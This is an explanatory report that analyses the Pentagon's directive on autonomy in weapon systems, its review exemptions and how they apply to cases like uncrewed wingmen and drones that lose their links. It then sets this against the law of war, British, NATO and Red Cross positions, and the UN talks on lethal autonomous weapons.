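Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, said the update was partly meant to give people inside and outside the Pentagon a common understanding of the directive.

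The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to a "human operator", while the 2023 definition refers only to an "operator". The new wording doesn't let a computer take that role, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive. It also required yearly reviews, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum directed the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI.

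The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no new version was public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. The Pentagon could have finished an update without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's main standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or use the phrase "human in the loop".

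Officials sometimes talk as if the directive required a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong if "in the loop" means, as it usually does, that an operator approves each target, because the directive explains how to get approval for autonomous weapons, which can attack without that step. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon, which is much closer to the text.

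A person can therefore exercise judgment before an attack begins, as a warship's crew does when it switches its gun to automatic mode. But a commander who sends an uncrewed jet to search a region for several hours can't foresee the situations it will encounter, so she gives her approval knowing much less than the crew does about what the weapon will attack.

The directive partly deals with this by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. For example, a commander's approval to attack radars in one valley tonight does not cover an attack in the next valley tomorrow. If the weapon can't stay within these limits, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

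The directive also requires controls to show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The military services must certify that operators have the training to exercise human judgment. These rules are directly relevant to the loss of the American F/A-18 in 2003. The Patriot director gave an order but misunderstood its effect, so a rule that a person must give an order before each shot would not necessarily have saved the aircraft.

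Requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" can therefore be more demanding than requiring a human in the loop, though it can also be less demanding, because the directive sets no minimum decision time and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. Much depends on how strictly the reviewers apply the standard.

### The two senior reviews

Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. It needs approval again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

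At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended limits, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it. Its developers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The officials also check that operators have adequate training, that lawyers have completed a full review, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could make it fail.

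The directive requires developers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Accepting some risk is sensible for missile defence, where holding fire is also dangerous. However, the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, so two sets of reviewers could reach different decisions from the same test results.

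An approved weapon needs another review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it substantially outside what officials approved. This could affect the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are meant to have swappable mission autonomy software. If new software changes only the route to a target that the pilot has chosen, the jet can remain a semi-autonomous weapon. If the software chooses targets, replacing it might require a new review even though the jet looks the same. The directive doesn't define how large a change must be to count as substantial.

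Using a prototype in real operations counts as fielding it, but tests, exercises and experiments don't, so a service can learn a good deal about a prototype before the second review.

The deputy defense secretary can also waive both reviews for "urgent military need", if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The directive doesn't set a time limit on the waiver or define "urgent". But the waiver covers only the reviews, so the weapon must still allow appropriate human judgment and comply with the law of war. The Institute for Law & AI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of Congress's fiscal 2026 defence act.

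### Do developers follow the rules?

The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, asked officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects how closely they followed related guidelines from 2021. Four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

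Three officials couldn't say whether monitoring would happen, which is worrying because the directive requires it before fielding. This doesn't show that anyone has broken the directive. The 10 projects included tools as well as weapons, some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. But the Pentagon has few people to help them. Its Responsible AI Division was authorised to hire 10 people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

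### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage "materiel targets" for local defence. They must be for intercepting time-critical attacks, or saturation attacks with more weapons than the defender can handle one by one. They may protect bases with people in them or crewed vehicles.
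3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend uncrewed vehicles on operations.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by disrupting a drone's electronics.

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and they must meet the human-judgment standard. An official should also record why each weapon is exempt. A regional commander would need specific approval to hunt for targets with a weapon that was exempted as a missile defence.

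The second exemption fits the defensive weapons that many armed forces already use. The weapon doesn't have to be on the vehicle it protects, because the text includes "networked" defence. A radar on one ship could therefore provide the data for a weapon on another.

The third exemption is wider because it doesn't require the defence to be local, or the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. Taken literally, it could exempt a supervised weapon from the review even if the weapon defended an uncrewed boat by destroying a distant launcher that had not fired yet. The directive doesn't settle whether attacking first counts as "defending". The wording gives broader permission to protect machines than to protect people, which is the opposite of what we would normally expect.

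Both exemptions also depend on the word "materiel", which the directive takes from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. In ordinary military usage it means equipment. Missiles and empty drones are clearly materiel. Fighters and speedboats are also equipment, but they have people inside, and the directive doesn't specify whether this takes them outside the exemptions. If the exemptions do cover them, the people inside could die in an attack that no senior official had reviewed.

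Many weapons for shooting down drones probably fall under the second exemption. The main checks left on them are testing, safety reviews and legal reviews, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's September 2026 memorandum is meant to speed up. A service must also notify the secretary's front office if an approving official takes more than 30 days to respond to a request, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This gives officials a stronger reason to decide quickly on weapons that already get less scrutiny.

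### Losing the radio link

The 2023 directive has no separate rule for a semi-autonomous weapon that loses communications. We have to work out the answer from the definitions.

If the link fails after the pilot selects a launcher, a semi-autonomous weapon can continue the attack and remain semi-autonomous, as a "fire and forget" missile does after launch. A weapon designed to pick another launcher by itself once the link has failed has an autonomous mode and does not fit the first exemption.

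The rule about limits also applies. Suppose the pilot approved an attack on the launcher within the next five minutes, and after six the jet still hasn't fired. The jet must then end the engagement or get more input, and without a link it can only end the engagement.

An operator-supervised weapon is harder to classify. It must be designed so that the operator can intervene and end an engagement, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". The glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. These passages suggest that a jet which keeps choosing targets when nobody can reach it isn't operator-supervised, even if its link worked at take-off. It would then lose the exemptions for supervised weapons. A lawyer could argue instead that the definition concerns the weapon's design, which doesn't change when an enemy jams the link. The first reading is better,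 because operators have little ability to intervene if their link works only when nothing has gone wrong.

### Five cases

The table applies the 2023 text to five situations. The classifications are interpretations, since the Pentagon hasn't published rulings on these cases.

| Situation | Class of weapon | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at an incoming missile | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
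| An uncrewed wingman intercepts a missile aimed at its crewed leader | Operator-supervised autonomous, if the pilot can stop it | Probably not |
| The wingman fires on a crewed fighter | Semi-autonomous if the pilot selected the fighter, autonomous if the wingman did | No if the pilot selected it; otherwise yes, with a possible exception for defence |
| The wingman attacks a new target after losing its link | Autonomous | Yes |
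| A group of uncrewed vehicles chooses targets within an approved area | Autonomous | Yes |

#### A ship's gun against a missile

A gun like the Phalanx in automatic mode is the clearest example of what the directive allows. It selects which missile to shoot at on its own, the crew can order it to hold fire, and it defends a crewed ship against an attack that leaves little time to respond.

The directive is less clear about how much time the crew needs for its supervision to count. It requires that the operator be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but doesn't specify a number of seconds. This is a bigger problem for an active protection system on a tank, because the crew can switch the system off but can't stop an individual shot. The system is exempt if being able to prevent a second mistaken shot is enough, but not if the crew must be able to stop the first,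 even though a rocket fired at close range is clearly a time-critical attack.

#### A wingman defending its leader

The wingman's missile defence fits the second exemption well because the target is a missile, the leader has a pilot aboard, and the exemption covers "networked" defence, which allows one aircraft to protect another. The main difficulty is supervision.

Suppose the wingman detects the missile when it is 15 km from the leader and closing at 1,000 metres per second. The wingman's software takes 3 seconds to track the missile, and the wingman's weapon takes 5 seconds to reach it, so the wingman must fire within 10 seconds of detection. If the wingman announces its plan after 3 seconds and waits as long as it can, the pilot has 7 seconds to stop it. If it fires as soon as it is ready, she has almost no time, but the wingman may get a second shot if the first misses.

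She is also the one under attack, so she may be too busy turning away to watch the wingman. The weapon would probably count as operator-supervised under the directive if her controls worked and she had trained with them. The tests would have to show whether she could supervise it in practice. It is also unclear whether a wingman 20 km away provides "local" defence.

If the same wingman can also search for and attack enemy aircraft by itself, that mode needs a senior review, even though the missile defence doesn't.

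#### A wingman firing on a crewed fighter

If the pilot selects the fighter and the wingman handles the aiming, timing and missile guidance, the wingman is a semi-autonomous weapon. The pilot can approve several aircraft at once, because the directive gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a specific target group. The software could then decide which to attack first. The pilot can't select "any enemy fighter" because that is too general.

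If the wingman itself selects the fighter as its target, it is an autonomous weapon, and using it for ordinary attacks would require a senior review. Whether defensive shots would require one is less certain. The exemption for protecting crewed aircraft is about intercepting attacks, which fits shooting down a missile better than shooting down the fighter that launched it. The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles doesn't mention interception, so if a crewed fighter counts as materiel, a supervised wingman might be allowed to shoot one down to defend itself without any senior review of that capability.

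It would be strange if the wingman then had more freedom to kill a pilot in defence of a machine than in defence of its own leader, but it could. The Pentagon could avoid this by specifying that crewed vehicles aren't materiel targets, although some existing defences against fast boats might then become subject to the review.

#### A wingman that meets a new target after losing its link

The directive doesn't forbid this attack. A service could propose a wingman that hunts for launchers while out of contact, and senior officials could approve it after both reviews. Without that approval or a waiver, commanders can't use the wingman that way. If it is approved only as a semi-autonomous weapon, it must not attack the new target, no matter how valuable the target is or how long the link has been down.

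A wingman that is attacked while it has no link needs to defend itself quickly, more than almost any other aircraft, but it may not qualify for the exemption from senior review because nobody can supervise it. It could still turn away or release decoys. The Pentagon could also put it through the review before a war, which seems better than relying on a doubtful exemption during one.

#### A group choosing targets in an approved area

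If a commander marks 10 square kilometres and lets a group of drones attack any tank they find there, she has approved an area but not selected a target, so the drones are autonomous weapons and need a senior review. If she selects a particular formation of tanks, the drones can divide the tanks among themselves and remain semi-autonomous.

The directive doesn't mention swarms, and it's unclear whether reviewers should treat each drone or the whole group as the weapon. A drone on its own might reliably attack the right tank, but 20 drones that share information might all copy one drone's mistake. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is a good reason to test the group together. They would still have to decide how many group sizes to test, since the enemy will shoot some drones down.

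A substantial change in the weapon's surroundings requires a new review, so an approval based on tests in open desert shouldn't automatically cover a town of the same size.

### Plans for AI to act first

Under the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine, AI is expected to start actions while people monitor it. But an official asked about the doctrine said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official added that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets, according to NDTV.

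These statements can both be true, because the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present. Still, a Phalanx in automatic mode does select and strike targets. The official may not count its fixed rules as AI, or shooting down a missile as a critical decision. Either definition would make the assurance true, but we would then learn little from it about the defensive weapons that act fastest.

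The doctrine doesn't replace the directive. A system that initiated attacks while a person merely monitored it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and would need a senior review unless exempt. The doctrine matters in practice because commanders and planners who expect such systems may ask the services to develop them. It warns that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon hasn't released the doctrine, and the only public version dates from 2018.

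### Criticism and defence of the directive

Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth six questions about the planned update, with answers due by 26 June 2026. He asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting US troops. He also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed adversaries' efforts to cause or exploit accidents so that allies would restrict American bases and flights, according to Gallego's office.

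The directive has a weakness on friendly fire. Defensive systems are the autonomous weapons most likely to go without the senior review, and Patriot, which shot down two friendly jets in 2003, is a defensive system. The directive's testing and training rules address many of the problems that led to those losses, but three senior officials won't necessarily check that a service has followed them. Reviewing every defensive weapon would delay equipment that troops may need urgently. A narrower remedy would be to review only those meant for use where there are many friendly aircraft.

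CSIS objects that the directive focuses on the weapon and neglects the software that finds targets for it. Suppose an officer has an hour to approve a program's list of 60 targets, or one minute for each. The missiles he then sends are semi-autonomous weapons because he selected the targets, but the program may count as an ordinary computer tool outside the directive. The program could influence who dies much more than the software in the missiles does.

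CSIS therefore wants the Pentagon to treat the whole software kill chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would help catch mistakes made long before anyone fires. But it would be hard to decide where the chain starts, because maps, weather data and communications software also affect attacks. A rule for software that nominates or ranks targets would cover the example without extending the directive to all military software.

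Defenders of the directive can point out that it adds a senior review to the approvals that other weapons already need. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presented the 2023 update as part of a commitment to being a transparent leader in responsible policy. The claim of transparency is stronger for the rules than for how the Pentagon applies them, because the directive doesn't require it to publish which weapons it has reviewed, approved or exempted.

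Just Security has published an argument for updating the directive's definitions instead of overhauling them. The five cases mostly support that position. Observers can usually tell whether a person or a machine selected the target, and this distinction still applies when the software improves. The meanings of "materiel", "local defense" and supervision during jamming are harder to settle. The Pentagon could clarify all three in a few sentences without changing the basic classes.

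### What Congress may do

The directive is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can change it. Several members of Congress want to put limits into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to send the full Senate a version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill that includes Senator Mark Kelly's amendment on autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal reports that the amendment would write the 2023 directive into law and override Trump's order for an update if that update removed people from the kill chain. Kelly voted against the bill, partly because of its cost.

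According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate text would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This would make it harder for the Pentagon to abandon the standard. But the text doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and a commander can be responsible for an attack she had no chance to stop. By itself, the text would allow a Phalanx in automatic mode and probably a wingman that picks its own targets after a senior review.

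The House Armed Services Committee's version of the legislation would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". Extending the directive would address part of CSIS's criticism, because planning software can influence which targets a person considers.

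Other proposals go further. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from deploying most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes a bill that would prohibit three military uses of AI, including the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons. A bipartisan House bill would legally require human oversight. Representative Don Beyer, a supporter, said no machine should have the power "to decide to kill a human being on its own", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

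Beyer's principle is simple, but applying it would require settling how to treat crewed vehicles, which the directive does not do. Destroying a missile involves no decision to kill anyone, but attacking a crewed speedboat might, even if the gun's software recognises only the boat.

Axios also reports that the military's use of AI in the 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, caused tension with the AI company Anthropic over its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Unlike a law, a company's limits apply only to its own products, so they would not bind the Pentagon if it chose another supplier.

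Advocacy groups asked both armed services committees to use the defence bill to keep people in control of lethal decisions. Carson, Steinhauser and Beall (2026), in *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, warned that weak rules could lead to avoidable civilian deaths and uncontrolled escalation. They argued that the United States could lead in military AI without letting machines make life-or-death decisions. The final bill was increasingly likely to contain substantive measures on military AI, according to a separate Just Security analysis of the proposed laws.

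That outcome became less certain after the November elections. Democrats were due to control both chambers in the next Congress, and the parties still disagreed about military spending and possible further action against Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a combined bill in late November, and no final text was public by early December. The provisions on autonomous weapons could therefore fail because of an unrelated dispute, and the Pentagon could then rewrite the human-judgment standard and the exemptions without a vote in Congress.

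## What do the law of war and other governments require?

The law of war binds every state that fights, and the Pentagon can't rewrite it as it can its own directive on autonomous weapons. Many of the rules on attacks come from a 1977 treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as binding custom. The treaty doesn't mention autonomous weapons, and nothing in it requires a person to approve each shot.

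Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to check that a target is military and to limit harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues that distinction and precautions require human judgment. The rules don't specify when a person must exercise that judgment.

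### A missile over open sea

The treaty counts defensive fire as an attack, so the rules apply to a warship's gun. Suppose a crew sees no other ships or aircraft nearby and puts the gun in automatic mode at 14:00. A missile arrives at 14:10, and the gun shoots it down.

The crew could do nearly all the legal work before 14:00. It dealt with distinction by choosing firing rules that few objects other than missiles meet, and by checking that no airliner or friendly aircraft was due. Proportionality was easy to satisfy, because nobody is aboard a missile and the stray bullets fall into empty water. After 14:00 the crew mainly has to keep watching the area. If a civilian helicopter appears at 14:05, the crew must hold fire or switch to manual mode, but it has minutes to do so.

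### A truck on a road

Suppose instead that a commander sends a drone at 14:00 to destroy an army truck carrying ammunition along an empty road. The drone needs 30 minutes to get there and loses its radio link on the way. At 14:20, families fleeing the fighting start walking along the road. By 14:30 there are 200 people spread evenly over a kilometre, and the drone finds the truck among them. If the warhead can kill anyone within 30 metres, about 12 people are in danger, or more if the ammunition explodes.

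The truck is still a lawful target. The commander's judgment about proportionality was sound when she made it, but she was judging an attack on an empty road. Somebody needs to judge proportionality again close to the moment of firing.

Software might be able to count the 12 people, but the law doesn't set a permitted number. The answer depends partly on how much the ammunition matters to the battle, which may have changed since 14:00. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, argues in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that machines lack the judgment to weigh civilian harm against military advantage as a situation changes.

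The commander can partly avoid this problem by using a fixed rule that requires no weighing by the drone. For example, she could have it programmed to abort if it detects anyone within 100 metres of the truck. This gives up some lawful attacks to prevent unlawful ones. It works only if the drone can detect people, and it may miss those inside cars or under trees.

| Rule | Missile over open sea | Truck on the road |
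|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Before activation, if the crew knows what else is flying nearby | Partly before launch, but the drone must still find the right truck |
| Proportionality | Before activation, because the area is empty | Close to firing, unless the drone aborts whenever people are near |
| Precautions | Before activation, followed by a watch for new arrivals | Before launch and again during the flight |

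### How long an advance decision can hold

The law sets no limit in minutes or square kilometres. A commander has to ask how likely it is that the facts behind her decision have changed. If groups of civilians arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability that at least one has arrived after t hours is

1 − e^(−λt)

If one group of civilians arrives per hour on average, the probability that at least one has arrived is 8% after 5 minutes, 39% after 30 minutes and 63% after an hour. If a civilian ship or aircraft comes near the warship only once every 20 hours, the probability after an hour is about 5%, so the same hour-long decision is much safer at sea.

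Searching a larger area raises the risk in the same way as searching for longer. A drone that searches four similar roads for 15 minutes is as likely to meet new civilians as one that searches a single road for an hour, so a commander should set the limits on area and time together. The formula probably underestimates this risk because people don't flee at random. One bombardment can send a whole village onto the road at once.

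*Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. The number matters because each attack can change the scene. For example, after a drone strikes one truck, rescuers may run towards the next vehicle on its list.

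A limit on area also depends on the drone having an accurate position. In May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports one theory among Latvian officers, that Russian jamming disrupted the drones and they locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. Ukraine blamed Russian interference but did not say that the drones had locked on by themselves. If the theory is right, a boundary stored in the drones' software might not have helped, because drones that had lost their position could have crossed it without detecting the crossing.

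### Cancelling an attack that nobody can reach

The duty to cancel an attack arises when a problem "becomes apparent". Once the link to the drone has failed, the commander can't learn of a problem on the road, so on a narrow reading she has no duty to cancel. But that reading would reward armed forces for using weapons they can't watch.

The duty makes more sense when read together with the precautions she must take before launch. If she knows she may be unable to cancel, she has to allow for that by choosing an emptier road, shortening the search, setting strict conditions for aborting, or using a weapon she can recall. If none of these would keep the expected harm within the law, she must not launch the drone.

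Armed forces already use weapons they can't recall, such as artillery shells. A shell usually lands within a minute or so, which leaves little time for civilians to enter the target area. A drone that searches for an hour gives them about 60 times as long.

The UN draft is only a partial remedy. It says states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy or deactivate itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone with a timer could comply even if nobody could recall it. A timer set for 14:45 would not have protected the families beside the truck at 14:30.

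### Weapons reviews and command responsibility

The 1977 treaty also requires states to review each new weapon and determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers might approve the drone for attacks on tanks in open desert but not on trucks on public roads. To assess distinction, they need good test results showing how often the software mistakes a bus for an army truck. But reviewers can't know who will be on a particular road on a particular afternoon, so the commander still has to judge the attack. The UN draft would require another review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets.

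Under the law of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine doesn't fit a drone well, because a machine can't commit a crime. But the commander may still be liable for her own decision to launch the drone. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if she knew that families used the road every afternoon and set no conditions for aborting the attack than if the families' arrival surprised everyone.

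Human Rights Watch argues that this leaves an accountability gap in both criminal and civil law. The gap exists when software makes a mistake that no tester or commander could reasonably have foreseen. An ordinary missile malfunction can also kill people without anyone having committed a crime, and the state may then owe compensation. But autonomous weapons could make such cases more common because the software makes more of the choices.

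The problem may already have arisen in Ukraine. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, cite a report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three civilians in July 2026. This was reportedly the first documented case there of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. If the report is accurate, it is stronger evidence than general claims about the V2U that Russia uses drones that pick their own targets. But someone launched the drone and presumably chose where it would search. An investigation would need to establish what that person knew about the area and the software.

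The UN draft says responsibility can't pass to machines and calls for a responsible chain of human command. It would also require states to have effective ways to investigate and report possible violations. These rules wouldn't make an unforeseeable mistake a crime, but they would make it harder for an armed force to call a mistake unforeseeable when its own records showed otherwise.

### Does the world need new rules?

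Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an unofficial automatic transcript, the Russian delegate argued that human control matters but that each state should decide what form it takes. He also said that autonomous weapons could make the law easier to follow. That is possible in some cases, because an inexpensive drone with nobody aboard can wait for a clearer view in a situation where a frightened soldier might shoot.

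Austria told the same meeting that without common rules, countries would interpret the law in many different ways, which could undermine it. Human Rights Watch has argued since 2012 that machines would have trouble telling civilians from the fighters who mix with them, because machines can't interpret subtle cues.

Russia is right that existing law applies to these weapons, since it already forbids an attack that planners expect to cause excessive harm. But in a case like the attack on the truck, two lawyers could agree on that rule and still disagree about whether a commander may let a drone search a road for 10 minutes or 10 hours. A new rule could settle such questions before an attack, but it would also forbid some attacks that would have harmed no civilians.

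In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, SIPRI researcher Blanchard objects to treating a treaty as the only choice states face. He wants them to spend less effort on whether to have a treaty and more on the details. For example, states could agree on time limits or testing standards before deciding whether to make them binding.

### Meaningful human control and the national standards

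Campaigners and many states want the law to require "meaningful human control". They generally mean that a person should understand the weapon and its surroundings, have enough time to decide, and be able to intervene, but there is no generally agreed definition. Whether a warship's gun in automatic mode meets the standard depends on whether a person must judge each missile or the crew can exercise control by choosing when and where to switch the gun on.

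According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN expert group asked delegates whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. Depending on the answer, the standard would either allow or prohibit most missile defences.

Britain's standard, set out in a 2022 policy, is "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", it doesn't require a person to approve each target. JSP 936, the defence ministry's directive on dependable AI, is meant to help put such policy into practice. A House of Lords committee criticised the government for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. Without a definition, outsiders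 can't easily tell whether a new weapon complies with the policy or reflects an unannounced change to it.

NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons* mentions lawfulness, responsibility and accountability among them. The principles also include governability, which covers the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Governability is directly relevant to a jet with no radio link, but the principles don't specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene.

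In a 2019 paper to the UN group, Australia called its approach a "system of control". The approach counts the controls that people apply throughout a weapon's life, including design, testing, training, rules of engagement and decisions about each mission. This describes the warship's gun well, because people make the judgments behind a shot at different times. The danger is that many earlier controls can look impressive even though none of them would have revealed the families on the road.

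China told the group in 2022 that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, has no human control at any point in its task, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. If the ban applies only to weapons with all five features, it would cover almost nothing that a sensible commander would want. The drone sent after the truck, for example, would fall outside the ban if its software couldn't learn, even with no timer and no link.

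### Will Britain let AI choose targets?

The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that British ministers were re-examining whether humans should always choose the targets of lethal weapons, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, said that there must always be a human in the loop, but also that Britain must be able to take the human out "when required", because its enemies wouldn't care about keeping one. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) isn't independent confirmation, because it relied on the Financial Times for the British part of its story.

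Carns had some grounds for insisting that he was describing existing policy. He noted that some British missiles already fly out, identify targets and strike them. The 2022 policy requires human involvement appropriate to the context, which could mean a decision before launch. Britain told the UN in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, but it defined these as weapons without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A weapon that chose its own target could therefore be consistent with Britain's statement if a commander had set suitable limits.

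The UK government has not announced a change since then. Its *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) puts more than £5 billion into autonomous systems over four years and promises clear policies on dependable and responsible AI. After the UN conference in November, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must still have human involvement, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. The reports were right that officials were debating the question, but they don't show that Britain has decided to let AI choose whom to attack.

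Britain is already buying software that helps people choose targets. In January 2026 the defence ministry named 26 companies to develop such tools over four years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). CSIS's criticism of the US directive applies here too, because such software can influence which targets people choose without a change in policy.

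### What the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In a working paper for the UN talks, ICRC (2026) recommends banning those that target people directly and restricting the others to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. A civilian truck carrying ammunition is a military target only because of how it is being used, so this rule would prohibit an autonomous weapon from attacking it.

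Since 2021 the organisation has also called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and for limits on how long, how widely and how often other autonomous weapons may operate. It suggests using these only where no civilians are present. People would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

The warship's gun would fit these rules well. Its target, an anti-ship missile, is military by nature, the gun covers a small area, the sea around it is often empty, and a crew is watching. It is less clear that a tank's active protection system would fit, because civilians may be nearby and because, as under the US directive, being able to switch the system off may or may not count as supervision.

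A purpose-built attack drone is military by nature, but a hobby drone carrying a grenade may be military only by use. A rule that lets automatic guns fire only at objects that are military by nature might therefore stop them from shooting at the hobby drone, even though they are meant for such fast threats. Drafters could solve this with an exception for objects that are carrying out an attack.

The Red Cross proposal would restrict weapons that search for targets much more tightly. According to the Financial Times, Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can find and strike infantry and 47 categories of military equipment. Its makers would have to remove the infantry mode, and its users could send it after equipment only under supervision. An uncrewed jet that kept choosing targets after losing its link would break the supervision rule. Attacks on crewed tanks would probably remain legal, because the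 weapon targets the vehicle and the ban covers weapons that target people directly.

### The UN talks

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

The December 2025 draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A weapon can fit this description even if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand, and even if it doesn't kill anyone. Automatic missile defences therefore seem to fit, though the draft leaves room to exclude some types later.

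The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that weapons comply with the law. It lists measures that states "should" take, such as keeping a human responsible for the legal assessment and stopping software from significantly changing its own mission. The draft directly prohibits weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, but it has no separate prohibition on weapons that lack human control. At a meeting before the group's March 2026 session, one delegation wanted to add that prohibition, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

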